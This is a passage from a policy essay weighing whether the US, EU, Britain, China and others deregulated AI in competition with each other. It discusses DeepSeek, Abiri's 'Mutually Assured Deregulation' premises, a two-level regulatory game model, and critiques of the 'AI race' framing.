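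DeepSeek did supply an argument for deregulation. On 27 January David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. He added that China obviously would not. But China had regulated generative AI since 2023, and Barfield cites R1's resistance to questions about Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen Square crackdown as an example of those rules at work.

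The investment boom is harder to test as an explanation because it began before 2025 and has no single date. It meant more money was at stake for any government that believed rules would decide where it went, and it may have encouraged the promises of growth that accompanied the British and EU changes. But South Korea and Japan also experienced the boom and the emergence of DeepSeek, and both passed new AI laws.

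In 2026 a different shock pushed several governments towards tighter control. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that Japan, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, revised its AI plan after only six months. Trump ordered tests of models' hacking abilities that June, and in October Britain sought the power to make some developers test theirs. These governments could have reached similar conclusions independently, since the models threatened all their computer networks. A common shock could also explain some of the earlier loosening, so similar timing alone does not show that governments were competing.

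### Arguments that treat deregulation as competitive

The best-known argument that governments are deregulating against each other is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri. He sets out three premises that must all hold before giving up oversight to win the AI race makes sense:

- A short burst of speed must produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Rules must slow developers enough to matter.
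- Reaching the frontier first must bring more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. He counters the first with Stanford figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a public ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. This is good evidence that leads can be short, but a short lead could still matter if a country could use it to secure its networks or gain a military advantage.

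His evidence on the second premise is mixed. Companies that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator got authorisation 40% faster than usual, but that is a comparison with ordinary regulation, not with no regulation. He also reports that a mandatory Chinese security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE chatbot by about six months, which supports the claim that rules cause delay. He says later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

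On the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulated AI would give everyone, including a country's enemies, tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Mythos episode supports this argument, because in 2026 American officials themselves decided that an unrestricted model could weaken national security.

The truth of the premises does not settle whether governments acted on them or responded to each other. Abiri documents plenty of American rhetoric about China, which is evidence that officials cared about strategic rivalry. He has less evidence that deregulation was mutual. His main Chinese example is from July 2023, when Beijing dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments. Three months later Biden added his reporting duty, so the United States first responded to a Chinese cut with a new rule. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence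 on Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its deliberations are closed.

*AI Regulation* (2024), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models regulation more formally, as a strategic game played at two levels. Within one country, the government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may then leave the market. Jonathan Reynolds feared that companies would take this last step in Britain.

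At the global level, governments compete for investment and strategic advantage while companies exploit the differences between them. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion |
| International harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules because differences have become costly |
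| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict market's standard worldwide |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules even if companies must build separate products or leave |

None of these is a race to the bottom, though the authors warn that companies could push governments to harmonise around weak rules. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries act independently in the areas that matter most to them, such as computing or training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. According to the published version, *AI regulation* (2025), governments face a trade-off because different rules let companies shop for the laxest, but preventing that may split the market. Groups of like-minded countries may then agree on shared rules.

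Part of the forecast has proved correct. The EU, South Korea, Japan and the United States still regulate AI very differently. But South Korea adopted an American threshold without a treaty, and New York brought its law closer to California's, so some standards are spreading by imitation.

The model assumes that governments compete and respond to one another, so it cannot show that a particular government did so. The paper interprets Trump's Order 14179 as a signal meant to attract AI investment, which goes beyond the order's text, and described the EU's response at the time as "still pending". It also allows for lobbying strong enough to capture a regulator, so the same cut in regulation could fit competition between states or pressure from companies at home.

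The Heinrich Böll Foundation argues most directly that the EU and the United States deregulated to compete for investment when they should be cooperating. Its main evidence is that the Commission proposed the Omnibus in the same week that a draft of Trump's order on state laws leaked, but one week is too short for either to have caused the other. The foundation also cites industry lobbying, Draghi's report and rumours of talks with American officials, which fit domestic politics or coercion at least as well as competition. It therefore mostly assumes that the EU and the United States were responding to each other, although its warning about the people who lose protection does not depend on that assumption.

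### The race as an argument against rules

Some scholars think the "AI race" is largely a story that helps those who want fewer rules. Abiri cites several of them, including Paul Scharre (*Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory*) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (*The Most Dangerous Fiction*). Ó hÉigeartaigh calls China's 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed" and reports that Chinese analysts feared the rules would slow domestic firms more than Western ones. American politicians who opposed rules on the grounds that China had none were mistaken.

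The argument also predates the current boom and has been used for other causes. Abiri recalls that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz cited the race to argue against "European-style regulations" on AI.

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) applies the argument about China to competition law. It objects that countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea have proposed or passed rules like the EU's Digital Markets Act, while Chinese rivals face no comparable burden at home. This objection concerns rules for large platforms, so China's AI rules do not refute it. But if ITIF is right about how many countries are adding such rules, fear of Chinese competition has not stopped those countries from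 regulating.

The race argument can be convenient for lobbyists and still be true, or at least sincerely believed. American export controls suggest that officials in Washington do believe part of it. Abiri notes that restrictions on chip sales to China cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter, and a government merely doing favours for its technology companies would have had no reason to impose that loss. Officials who believe in the race may cut rules because of it even if they are wrong, just as governments in the worked example cut rules over investment that would never have moved.
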